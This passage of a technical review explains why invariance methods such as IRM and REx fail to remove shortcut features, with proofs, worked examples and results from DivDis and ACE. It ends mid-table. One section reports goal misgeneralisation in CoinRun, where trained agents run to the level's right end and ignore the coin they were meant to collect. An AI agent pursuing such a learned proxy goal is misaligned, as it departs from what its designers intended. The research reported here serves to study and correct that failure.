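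$$\delta_k^2 x^2 + 2\delta_k x\,\mathbb{E}[U] + \mathbb{E}[U^2].$$

A quadratic can take the same value at two points but not at three. Equal risk under three interventions therefore requires $\delta_k = 0$, which contradicts the choice of $X_k$.

In the two-variable example with $\sigma^2 = 10$, setting $X_2$ to $x$ gives the rule $aX_1 + bX_2$ a risk of $10(1-a)^2 + 10 + b^2x^2$. The values $x = 5$ and $x = -5$ give the same risk for every $b$, so comparing them cannot show whether the rule uses the shortcut. Adding a third value, such as 0, forces $b$ to be 0. Three interventions on $X_1$ then force $a$ to be 1.

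With 20 inputs, the risk extrapolation theorem requires 60 environments, which is more than IRM's theorem requires. Each environment must come from a precise intervention, and such interventions are rare outside a laboratory. Krueger and colleagues adapt a proof for invariant causal prediction and show that equal risks can replace the earlier proof's stricter requirement on the errors.

Krueger and colleagues also prove a version for nonlinear models, but it assumes equal risk under every possible intervention on the inputs, of which there are infinitely many. They offer the result only as insight into the principle.

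### Counting the shortcut features

The theorems so far describe conditions that are sufficient for success, and leave open what happens with fewer environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, answer this for a simple classification model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, with the same probabilities in every environment. Given the label, the robust features $z_c$ and the shortcut features $z_s$ are independent and follow

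$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_s \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ of the shortcuts change with the environment, while $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ stay fixed. The model receives $x = f(z_c, z_s)$, where $f$ loses no information. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the objective itself.

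Let $d_s$ be the number of shortcut features. For linear $f$ and a linear representation, they prove a sharp threshold:

- With $m > d_s$ environments, every useful representation that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the shortcuts, under conditions that they call mild.
- With $m \leq d_s$ environments whose means are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses the shortcuts and has a lower risk than the best robust predictor.

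In the second case, even solving the IRM problem perfectly gives the wrong answer, because each environment after the first removes only one dimension of shortcuts. With 100 shortcut features and three environments, the representation can still contain 98 dimensions of shortcuts.

Two shortcuts can pass IRM's test together even if each fails alone. In a small example, the data have one robust feature with mean $y$ and two shortcuts, $A$ and $B$, all Gaussian with variance 1. In the first training environment $A$ has mean $2y$ and $B$ has mean $y$, and in the second these means are swapped. The best coefficient for such a feature is twice its mean at $y = 1$, divided by its variance. For $A$ alone it is 4 in the first environment and 2 in the second, so IRM would reject $A$. But $A + B$ has mean $3y$ and variance 2 in both environments, so its best coefficient is 3 in both and IRM would not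 reject it.

The table gives the accuracy of three predictors that satisfy IRM's constraint. The last column is for an environment where $A$ has mean $-2y$ and $B$ has mean $-y$.

| Features used | Accuracy, either training environment | Accuracy, shortcuts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Robust feature only | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| $A + B$ only | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| Robust feature and $A + B$ | 99.0% | 6.8% |

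A third training environment in which both shortcuts have mean $2y$ would rule out the sum, because the sum's best coefficient there is 4. No other combination of $A$ and $B$ passes in all three environments.

The general proof works the same way. Rosenfeld and colleagues look for a direction $p$ such that $p^\top \mu_e = \sigma_e^2 \tilde\mu$ in every environment, for some fixed number $\tilde\mu$. The best coefficient for $p^\top z_s$ is then $2\tilde\mu$ everywhere. This is a system of $m$ linear equations in $d_s$ unknowns, which has a solution if the means are linearly independent. With more environments than shortcuts, the equations can generally be satisfied only by giving the shortcuts no weight.

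The threshold seems to be one too low when the variances differ. The proof for $m > d_s$ requires a certain ratio of variances and means to differ between environments, but with exactly $d_s + 1$ environments the ratio is always the same. For example, suppose there is a robust feature $z_c$ with mean $y$ and variance 1, and a single shortcut $z_s$ with mean $y$ and variance 1 in one environment, and mean $1.5y$ and variance 2 in the other. The combination $2.41z_c + z_s$ has a best coefficient of 1 in both environments, and is right 90% and 92% of the time, compared with 84% for $z_c$ alone. IRM would therefore keep the shortcut, even though there are two environments and only one shortcut feature. A third environment would normally rule out this combination.

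Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the threshold on simulated data with three robust features and six shortcuts. The robust features allowed 71.9% accuracy, and the shortcuts allowed 99.8% while their link to the label did not change. With fewer than six environments, IRM performed about as well as ERM and failed when the shortcuts reversed. With more than six, it did far better under the reversal and came close to the best robust predictor. At exactly six it occasionally succeeded, perhaps because the bad solution is then a single point that training can miss. The original IRM theorem would require ten environments here, since $d = 9$ and $r = 3$.

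In this experiment, IRM often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the researchers carefully tuned the penalty weight and learning rate.

### A predictor built only from shortcuts

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that when $m \leq d_s$, a predictor can satisfy the constraint, use no robust features at all and still make fewer training errors than the best robust predictor. The second row of the table above is an example. This is worse than a slight reliance on shortcuts, which might still be acceptable.

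The main condition is

$$\sigma_e \tilde\mu > \frac{\|\mu_c\|}{\sigma_c}.$$

Each side is the distance from zero to the mean of a combined feature, in standard deviations. The left side is for the best stable combination of shortcuts, and the right side is for the robust features. In the example, these are 2.12 and 1. (A second condition matters only if the classes are very unbalanced or barely separated.)

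To find out how often this happens, Rosenfeld and colleagues drew the environments' means at random. When the shortcuts had variance 1, the left side was close to $\sqrt{d_s - m}$, so each extra environment slightly weakened the best stable combination. The shortcut-only predictor kept its advantage until there were roughly $d_s - d_c$ environments, where $d_c$ is the number of robust features. With 100 shortcuts and 10 robust features, that is about 90 environments.

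### The nonlinear case

For a linear model, each extra environment removes some of the remaining solutions. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to prove a similar result for nonlinear representations but could not find a suitable version of linear general position. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that no such version exists, because a nonlinear model can behave differently on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

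They construct a predictor that does this. If the shortcuts have variance 1, nearly all examples from an environment lie about $\sqrt{d_s}$ from their class mean in high dimensions. They draw a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_s}$, with $\epsilon$ slightly above 1, around each training mean $\mu_e$ and around each opposite point $-\mu_e$, which is the mean of the other class. The representation outputs only the robust features inside the balls and adds the shortcuts outside them, where the classifier gives the shortcuts the same weights as ERM does.

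The share of training examples outside the balls is at most

$$p_\epsilon = \exp\left(-\frac{d_s \min\left(\epsilon - 1,\ (\epsilon - 1)^2\right)}{8}\right).$$

With 100 shortcut features and $\epsilon = 2$, this is about four in a million. The constructed predictor matches the best robust predictor on all other training examples, and its IRM penalty is roughly proportional to $p_\epsilon^2$. A researcher would need about 270,000 examples to expect even one on which the two differ. On those examples the constructed predictor matches ERM, which has the lower training risk, so it may even achieve a lower objective value than the robust predictor.

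The difference appears in a new environment whose mean is far from the centres of all the balls. Nearly every example then falls outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like ERM. If the shortcuts have also reversed strongly enough, it is wrong more than 97% of the time. This can happen when the reversal is in a new direction, for example to the negative of an average of several well-separated training means. An exact reversal of one training environment would not cause this failure, because the balls around the opposite points cover it.

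Training environments that covered the whole range of possible shortcuts would prevent the problem. But Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ERM or DRO would probably do just as well with such data, so they see no fundamental advantage to IRM in the nonlinear case.

This conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. The theorem shows that some bad predictor scores almost perfectly on the objective, but not that gradient descent would find it. A network would have to learn to ignore the shortcuts in some regions and use them in others, and it might more easily learn to ignore them everywhere. The theorem does show that a low IRM penalty in training is not enough to guarantee that a neural network will work in distant environments.

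### The same problems for REx

With small changes, the same constructions also make REx fail. In the example with $A$ and $B$, the sum has the same distribution given the label in both training environments, so a predictor that uses the sum has the same risk in both. The variance penalty in V-REx is then zero, and no penalty weight makes the robust feature preferable. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this in general for $m \leq d_s$ when the shortcuts have the same variance in every environment.

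When the variances differ, equal coefficients no longer imply equal risks, so REx may penalise the combination that IRM accepts. REx can instead accept a combination for which $p^\top \mu_e$ is proportional to the standard deviation $\sigma_e$ rather than the variance, because the error rate is then the same in every environment. Such a shortcut-only predictor can also beat the best robust predictor, under a condition much like IRM's. In simulations, this condition held for about as many environments as IRM's did.

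The nonlinear predictor needs no change. It differs from the best robust predictor on at most a fraction $p_\epsilon$ of the training examples, so the variance of its error rates is at most $p_\epsilon^2/4$.

These results are consistent with REx's theorem, which assumes three precise interventions on every input. A handful of ordinary environments provides much less information.

### Why two environments often suffice

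IRM has nevertheless succeeded with very few environments. Colored MNIST has two, and the eight linear test problems each have three, despite having ten shortcut features. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that in such problems, only the robust representation gives each feature value the same average label in two different environments.

The Gaussian model offers a more specific explanation. Colored MNIST has only one shortcut, colour, so two environments outnumber it. The linear problems have ten shortcut features, but a single noise level controls all the differences between environments, so the shortcuts do not vary independently. The negative result for $m \leq d_s$ assumes linearly independent means, which requires the environments to differ in many separate ways. Two environments are enough for any number of shortcut features if the variances are equal and the means are different multiples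 of one vector, so that all the shortcuts strengthen or weaken together. Any combination of shortcut features that passes in both environments then has mean zero and predicts nothing.

The number of environments needed therefore depends on how many ways the shortcuts vary independently. In the cow photographs, the grass, light and camera might all change together from one country to another, or each might change by a different amount. Users rarely know in advance how many independent variations there are, so success with two environments on a designed dataset is a poor guide to how many a new problem needs.

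Arjovsky and colleagues also suggest that testing nonlinear classifiers, which IRMv1 does not do, might reject more shortcuts with the same number of environments.

### How much data does each method need?

All the results above assume that the risks are known exactly. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) find that the number of examples IRM and ERM need in practice depends on the type of shift.

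Under covariate shift, both methods have the same ideal solution. Suppose that a user is choosing from $|\mathcal{H}|$ candidate models, accepts a probability $\delta$ of failure, and wants a risk within $\nu$ of the best possible. If the loss never exceeds $L$, it is enough for ERM to have

$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

examples. For IRM, the 2 becomes a 4, and a second requirement applies that does not grow with the number of models. With a million models and $\delta = 0.05$, the change from 2 to 4 raises the number of examples by only 4%. There is no clear winner in this case.

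The methods part ways when some inputs are effects of the label, or when a hidden cause influences both an input and the label. ERM then converges to a model that uses the shortcut, and more data does not help. IRM gets within a distance $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the robust weights with a number of examples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted size of the penalty. Halving the distance therefore takes 16 times as much data. (An early version of the proof for linear models contained an error, which the current version corrects.)

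This guarantee requires many environments. For linear models, Ahuja and colleagues use a condition that implies linear general position of degree 1, and so requires more than $2d - 1$ environments. For polynomial models of degree $p$, the number grows in proportion to $d^p$, so a quadratic model with $d = 20$ inputs needs on the order of 400.

The environments must also differ by a clear margin. Vectors $q_e$ that barely span the whole space are hard to distinguish from sampling error, so Ahuja and colleagues set a minimum for the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix built from these vectors. This eigenvalue measures how far the vectors extend in the direction where they extend least.

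They tested these predictions on four versions of Colored MNIST, using two training environments and between 1,000 and 60,000 examples. In the covariate-shift version, the label always matches the digit, and colour is linked to the label only because they selected certain pairs of digit and colour more often. IRM and ERM performed similarly on this version, but IRM did better on the other three: the original, one in which a hidden cause creates the link, and a mixture of those two.

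The hidden cause was the random flip that produces the label noise. Colour depended on whether a label had been flipped, so it contained information about the label that the digit's shape did not. In this version, test error was 45% for IRM and about 70% for ERM, but random guessing would give 50%. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that shortcuts created by a hidden cause may take more data to remove than shortcuts that are effects of the label.

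## What happens when the shortcut and the robust feature are perfectly correlated?

Extra environments help only if the shortcut's link to the label changes between them. If every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand in every country, IRM and REx have no variation in that link to compare, no matter how many countries the photographs come from.

The table describes three versions of this problem, which have different consequences. Colored MNIST can illustrate all three if colour is equally accurate in both training environments. The accuracies in the table follow from how each version is built and are not experimental results.

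| What colour copies | Colour right | Shape right | Effect of the penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label before noise is added | 75% in both environments | 75% | None, because colour and shape tie |
| The final label | 100% in both | 75% | Both methods select colour |
| The final label, with 15% of copies wrong | 85% in both | 75% | None, because the ERM solution has zero penalty |

The next three subsections prove these effects. The numbers in them are also calculated, mostly for the two-variable example in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

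### The shortcut copies the robust feature

Let $f$ be a model that uses the robust feature and $g$ a model that uses the shortcut, and suppose that they give the same output on every training input. Then for any loss and any scale $w$,

$$R^e(w \cdot f) = R^e(w \cdot g) \quad \text{in every training environment } e.$$

IRMv1 uses only the risk and its derivative at $w = 1$, and REx uses only the risk, so each objective has the same value for $f$ as for $g$. This is true at every penalty weight and for every way of splitting the data, so methods that infer the environments cannot distinguish $f$ from $g$ either.

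In the two-variable example, replace the equation for $X_2$ with $X_2 \leftarrow X_1$. The predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ then has a risk of

$$\sigma^2(1 - a - b)^2 + \sigma^2,$$

which depends only on the sum $a + b$. ERM, IRM and REx all reach their minimum wherever $a + b = 1$. The rules $(1, 0)$, $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0, 1)$ are equally good in training, but if $X_2$ changes sign in an environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$, their risks are 10, 20 and 50. If $X_2$ can take any value at all, only the rule with $b = 0$ has a bounded risk.

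Which of the tied rules training produces depends on the optimiser. Gradient descent that starts from zero changes $a$ and $b$ by equal amounts, so it ends at $(0.5, 0.5)$. Changing the shortcut's units so that $X_2 = 3X_1$ moves the endpoint to $(0.1, 0.3)$, where 90% of the prediction comes from $X_2$. With $X_2 = X_1/3$, the share is 10%. How much the model relies on the shortcut therefore depends on the choice of units, which carries no information about causes.

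Neural networks have biases that don't come from the training data. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time, although nothing in training favoured colour over shape.

### The shortcut copies the label

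Now let $X_2 \leftarrow Y$ in both environments. The rule that predicts $Y$ by $X_2$ makes no errors, so its risk is zero in both environments and the variance of its risks is zero. Its IRM penalty is also zero, because no rescaling can improve a perfect prediction. Neither method's objective can be negative, so this rule minimises both at every penalty weight.

The causal rule, $X_1$, also has zero IRM penalty, but its training risks add up to 30. IRM favours the most accurate invariant predictor, which in these environments is the shortcut. A larger penalty or a better optimiser would not change this. If $X_2$ later changes sign in an environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$, the shortcut rule has a risk of 80 and the causal rule has a risk of 10.

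Label noise is the only reason one feature predicts the label better than the other. Without noise, $Y$ would equal $X_1$, so a shortcut that copied the label would also copy the robust feature.

*Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) calls shortcuts "spurious invariant features" if they are stable in every training environment but change in later ones. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) calls a related group "pseudo-invariant features". *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* constructs a simple setting in which IRM prefers an invariant predictor that does worse on new distributions.

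### Can a preference for compact features help?

Several papers propose removing such shortcuts with an information bottleneck, an extra term that favours representations carrying less information. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) gives an example in which IRM alone accepts a predictor that uses a shortcut, but adding the term excludes it. The conditional-entropy paper instead proposes penalising variation in the representation among examples with the same label. This can provably isolate the robust features if they vary less within each class than the shortcuts do and other assumptions hold.

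Its test results are mixed. In one ten-class dataset, each digit has its own typical colour in training, but colour and digit are independent at test. Test accuracy was 61.5% for IRM, 71.8% for IRM with the earlier bottleneck and 85.7% with the new penalty. On the standard Colored MNIST, the new penalty did not help, and all the methods scored between 16.5% and 18.4%. On one simulated dataset, adding environments raised accuracy more than any change of penalty did. IRM scored 52% with three environments and 86% with six, although the 86% had a spread of 18 points.

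An information bottleneck, which penalises the amount of information a representation carries, can also favour the shortcut. In a counterexample from *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), the robust feature takes the values −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, and its sign gives the label. The shortcut is ±1 in one training environment and ±0.5 in the other, and its sign also matches the label. A classifier based on the shortcut makes no training errors but gets every test example wrong when the sign reverses. The bottleneck favours the shortcut because the shortcut carries only one bit of information in each environment, whereas the robust feature carries 2.58 bits.

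The size of the shortcut differs between the two environments. With labels of ±1 and squared loss, its best coefficient is 1 in the first and 2 in the second, so IRMv1 with a linear model would detect it. A more flexible model can remove this difference by keeping only the shortcut's sign, which equals the label in both environments.

### The correlation is imperfect but equally strong everywhere

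Even an imperfect shortcut can escape detection if the inputs and labels have the same joint distribution in every training environment. Let $f^*$ be the model with the lowest risk. Since $f^*$ is optimal in each environment, rescaling cannot improve it, and its IRM penalty is zero. Its risk is also the same in every environment, so its V-REx penalty is zero. ERM already finds $f^*$, and adding either penalty, at any weight, does not change the solution.

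In the version of Colored MNIST with 15% of the colours wrong in both environments, the best model combines colour and shape. When the two agree, they are right 94% of the time. When they disagree, colour is right 65% of the time, so the model follows colour. Its cross-entropy is about 0.35, compared with 0.56 for the best model that uses only shape. If colour is wrong 90% of the time at test, the combined model's accuracy falls from 85% to 10%.

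The environments can differ in other ways and still leave the shortcut undetected, as in the two-variable example when only the variance of $X_1$ changes. For this reason, Grunenwald and colleagues gave their shortcuts a different strength in each training environment.

### A shortcut that is perfect in only one environment

A perfect correlation in one environment causes no such problem if another environment has exceptions. For example, suppose $\sigma^2 = 10$ in both environments and $X_2$ equals $Y$ throughout the first. In the second, $X_2$ equals $Y$ except in a small share $\varepsilon$ of cases, where it is an unrelated draw with the same variance.

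For the predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$, the IRM conditions for the two environments can both hold only if $b = 0$ or $a = 1$, and $a = 1$ also requires $b = 0$. This leaves only the zero predictor and the causal rule, and the causal rule has the lower risk. For REx, the difference between the risks in the two environments is $20\varepsilon b(2 - a)$, which is zero when $b = 0$ or $a = 2$. The causal rule again has the lowest risk among the predictors that satisfy this condition.

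In principle, then, any share of exceptions is enough. But the IRM penalty on the shortcut rule is $(40\varepsilon)^2$ and the variance of its risks is $(20\varepsilon)^2$, so a tenfold drop in exceptions makes both penalties a hundred times smaller. The table gives the penalty weights above which each method prefers the causal rule to the pure shortcut rule, $X_2$. Removing the shortcut completely from a mixed rule requires even higher weights.

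| Exceptions in the second environment | IRMv1 penalty weight | V-REx penalty weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 2% | 30 | 120 |
| 0.2% | about 3,100 | about 12,500 |

### When the exceptions are rare

If two models make the same predictions on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of an environment's data, and the loss never exceeds $L$, then their risks differ by at most $\varepsilon L$. Only the examples on which they disagree provide evidence for choosing between them. How much those examples help ordinary training depends on what the shortcut copies in the rest of the data.

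The table gives the ERM weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ with unlimited data when every environment has the same share of exceptions. As before, an exception is an unrelated draw with the usual variance.

| Exceptions | $X_2$ usually copies $X_1$ | $X_2$ usually copies $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any weights that sum to 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2% | 1, 0 | 0.08, 0.94 |
| 10% | 1, 0 | 0.32, 0.76 |
| 50% | 1, 0 | 0.86, 0.29 |

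A shortcut that copies the robust feature adds no information about the label, so any exceptions make it a worse predictor than the robust feature. ERM then drops it without needing an added penalty. But if the shortcut copies a noisy label instead, it remains useful even when it is often wrong. ERM keeps it, and IRM and REx can remove it only if the share of exceptions differs between environments.

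Even in the easier case, training may stop before the weights converge. With 2% exceptions, gradient descent on the two weights corrects errors in their sum 99 times as fast as errors in how the sum is divided between them. With 0.1% exceptions, the ratio is about 2,000. Starting from zero, the weights quickly approach $(0.5, 0.5)$ and then drift slowly towards $(1, 0)$.

*Complexity Matters* (2024) studied a similar effect in neural networks trained on yes-or-no features. When the correlation was strong, the weights on the shortcut tended to stay large even after the network had confidently learned the robust feature. Retraining on more balanced data reduced those weights. A large network may also memorise the examples where the shortcut fails, which removes their influence on the training loss.

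The Waterbirds dataset shows how much a few examples can matter. Only 240 of its 4,795 training images (5%) show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) removed these images and tested JTT, a method that trains a model twice. The second round gives more weight to the examples that the first model got wrong. JTT's accuracy on the worst group of birds was 26.5%, compared with a published 86.7% when the 240 images were included. The two results may not use identical tuning, but JTT relies on giving more weight to exceptions to the shortcut, and the modified dataset has none.

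### An agent that ran right instead of seeking the coin

Langosco and colleagues found the same problem in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward. In training it was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, so "reach the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour and reward.

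Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. Training on varied levels did not prevent it, because the coin was always there at the right-hand end.

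When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels (about 2,000), agents missed it much less often, and randomising more levels reduced misses further. The agents learned this through ordinary reinforcement learning with no invariance penalty, as expected when a shortcut offers no advantage over the robust feature. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

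The 2% figure does not hold in every environment. Langosco and colleagues also used a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, and gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. Agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This may be because heading for the corner still works fairly well when the cheese is always near it, whereas a coin placed at random may be far from the end of the level.

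The CoinRun agent had also learned two different wrong goals. One of its networks chose actions, and another estimated how much reward would follow. The reward estimates were highest at the end wall, and the presence of a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. When the researchers made that wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The action network had learned to move right, while the value network had learned to assign high value to the wall. Both goals had coincided with reaching the coin during training.

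Langosco and colleagues, including Krueger, the lead author of the REx paper, suggest that invariant predictors might help an agent learn the true cause of its reward. But they specify diverse training environments. Grouping the original levels into environments would not have helped, because the coin was at the right-hand end of every level.

### Did IRM's authors already exclude these cases?

A defender of IRM can reply that these examples break its stated assumptions. Arjovsky and colleagues write that learning useful invariances requires some diversity across the training environments. In their cow example, the share of pictures with green pastures differs between countries.

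Their linear theorem also excludes all three cases. It applies only if the environments are in linear general position. In the two-variable example, this means that the gradients of the risk must span two dimensions for every wrong rule. If $X_2$ copies either $X_1$ or $Y$, the rule that uses $X_2$ alone has the lowest possible risk in every environment, so its gradients are all zero and span zero dimensions. If the environments have identical distributions, any given rule has the same gradient in each of them, so its gradients span at most one dimension.

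The reply is correct about the theorem, but it does not help a user decide whether a particular dataset meets the condition, because checking that requires knowing the robust rule, which the user is trying to find. When $X_2$ equals $Y$ in every training example, the data are equally consistent with $X_2$ being a shortcut and with $X_2$ determining $Y$, in which case it is the right feature to use.

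Environments chosen at random would almost never violate the condition, but real datasets often come from a single process that produces the same correlation every time. CoinRun, for example, puts the coin at the right-hand end of each level by default, so generating another 100,000 levels would reproduce the correlation.

### New data and counterfactual pairs

The most direct way to separate the shortcut from the robust feature is to collect examples in which they disagree, such as cows on sand. The conditional-entropy paper notes that enough environments could expose these shortcuts, but collecting labelled data from all possible environments is impractical.

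Counterfactual data can provide the same evidence more cheaply. A counterfactual pair consists of two versions of one example that differ only in the suspected shortcut and have the same label. If the value of $X_2$ changes from $x$ to $x'$ and the label stays the same, a predictor that gives both versions the same output must satisfy

$$b(x - x') = 0.$$

For a linear model, a single pair therefore forces $b$ to zero. This works whether $X_2$ was a copy of $X_1$ or of $Y$ in training. An image model would need many pairs, because it could learn to ignore the change in one picture but not in others.

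*Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* proposes adding supervision of this kind to the bottleneck method. *DDB* (2025) uses diffusion models, which generate images, to balance datasets with misleading correlations. In its example, a set of celebrity photographs, most of the blond people are women with long hair, so a classifier may learn to associate blond hair with gender.

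With both approaches, users must decide which feature to change and be confident that the label will still be correct afterwards. Someone who edits the background of a cow photograph has already judged that the background is irrelevant. IRM was attractive partly because users did not have to identify the shortcut, and counterfactual editing loses some of that advantage.

### Training several candidate predictors

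Lee and colleagues propose a way to find the alternatives without naming them in advance. Their method, DivDis, uses labelled training data and unlabelled data from the new setting, called the target data. It trains a network with several "heads", which are separate output layers on top of shared features. Every head must fit the training labels, but the heads' predictions on the target data should be as close to statistically independent as possible. The objective is

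$$\sum_i L_{\mathrm{source}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I_{\mathrm{target}}(f_i; f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\mathrm{reg}}(f_i).$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{source}}$ is the loss on the labelled data, and $I_{\mathrm{target}}$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are independent. The last term discourages a head from giving every target example the same label.

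Independence works better than maximum disagreement because two heads that always give opposite answers could both be using the same feature. In the cow example, one head can learn to recognise the animal and the other the background. They agree on every training picture, but their answers are independent on the target pictures if cows and camels each appear equally often on grass and sand.

Choosing between the heads takes a few labels. DivDis finds the target examples on which the heads disagree most, has them labelled and keeps the head that is most accurate on them. Lee and colleagues normally used 16 labels. In a test with images that each joined a picture of a digit to one of a vehicle, one label was enough to find the head that used the vehicle.

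They also modified several standard datasets so that the shortcut matched the label perfectly in training. The table gives accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO minimises the highest risk among known groups. The four CelebA tasks use different pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs.

| Task | ERM | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA, open mouth and lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
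| CelebA, attractiveness and smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA, wavy hair and high cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA, heavy make-up and big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI (text) | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis won five of the six comparisons, but they favoured it because ERM and Group DRO received neither the target data nor the extra labels. Lee and colleagues say they expected the older methods to fail. Their comparison of label efficiency is fairer. On the modified Waterbirds and CelebA data, DivDis with 4 target labels did better than two other methods trained on 128.

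The method requires unlabelled target data that contain the missing combinations, since without them there are no examples on which the heads can learn to disagree. The number of heads must also suit the problem. In a test with four features that all matched the label, four heads recovered more of the features than two did, but accuracy on the hardest one was still only 53.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

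Every head must also fit the training labels, which is a problem if the shortcut matches noisy labels exactly. If colour matched the label perfectly in Colored MNIST, a head that used shape would get 25% of the training labels wrong, and the loss would push it towards colour. Lee and colleagues tested a milder version with two input variables, where noise made the correct rule fail on some training examples, and one head still learned that rule. It is unclear how much noise the method can tolerate.

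On more realistic data, the gain was smaller. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show a chest drain, which treats the condition. On patients without a drain, DivDis raised the area under the curve (a measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones) from 0.717 to 0.737. The kind of solution the optimiser tends to find may also matter, and *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) studies how the choice of learning algorithm affects methods of this kind.

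### Asking a person which goal was meant

Stuart Armstrong and colleagues treat the problem as one of concept extrapolation, which *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines as the ability to take a concept, feature or goal from one context and extend it safely to a more general one. For CoinRun, this means producing both "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" as possible goals before choosing between them.

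In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested an algorithm called ACE on this task. The agent first trained with the coin always on the right. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and no rewards, and ACE used the recorded images to construct two candidate reward functions. One version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For the other version, a person looked at an image representing each candidate and picked the one that showed the intended goal, supplying one bit of information. That version then trained in the new levels with the chosen reward function.

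| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, reward chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The first row matters as a baseline because an agent that ignores the coin still runs into it more than half the time. The standard agent beats this baseline by 3.63 percentage points, a lead that may come only from avoiding obstacles. The ACE agent's lead of 16.20 points is harder to explain that way. In one recorded level, the ACE agent also went back for a coin that the standard agent ignored.

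Some of the improvement may still come from extra practice, since the ACE agent trained in the new levels and the standard agent did not. The ACE agent missed the coin in 28% of levels. ACE is proprietary, and Armstrong and a co-author worked for the company that developed it, so an independent replication would be useful. If the designers control the training levels, moving some of the coins is simpler than using ACE.

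Asking a person works best when the alternatives are easy to show and the right answer is obvious. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong describes a continuum of cases. A car painted a new colour is plainly still a car, but after an extreme change in how we understand the world, it may be unclear how an old concept should apply. A person could then see every candidate and still be undecided about which one was meant.

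## Why can the penalties fail even when the shortcut varies?

A model trained with IRM or REx can still rely on a shortcut whose link to the label clearly changes between training environments, because each penalty tests only part of what it is meant to enforce. In 2021 and 2022, researchers described several ways a model can pass these tests while relying on the shortcut, and they proposed fixes for most of them.

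### The scalar test accepts too much

The full IRM constraint compares the final classifier with every other classifier that could use the same representation. IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying the predictions by a number would lower the loss. Every predictor that passes the full test also passes this one, but some predictors pass only the IRMv1 test. Using a linear classifier with more features does not exclude them, because the linear test accepts exactly the same predictors however many features there are.

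*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* demonstrates the gap with a version of Colored MNIST reduced to two inputs, each coded as $+1$ or $-1$. The shape, $X_1$, indicates the wrong label 10% of the time in every environment. The colour, $X_2$, is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. Unlike in the original, shape is the better predictor in both training environments, so the problem looks easier.

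Let the model predict $aX_1 + bX_2$ with squared loss, and write $s$ for the mean of $X_2Y$, which is 0.6 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. The IRM penalty is zero when

$$a^2 + b^2 + 1.6\,s\,ab = 0.8\,a + s\,b.$$

Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves $b(1.6a - 1) = 0$. If $b = 0$, then $a$ is 0 (the useless predictor) or 0.8 (the robust one). If $b$ is not 0, then $a = 0.625$ and $b^2 = 0.109$, so $b$ is 0.33 or −0.33. These last two predictors use colour, and they have zero penalty in every environment where shape is wrong 10% of the time, however often colour is wrong.

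The table gives the losses, measured as half the squared error.

| Predictor | Weights on shape, colour | Training 1 | Training 2 | Colour wrong 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
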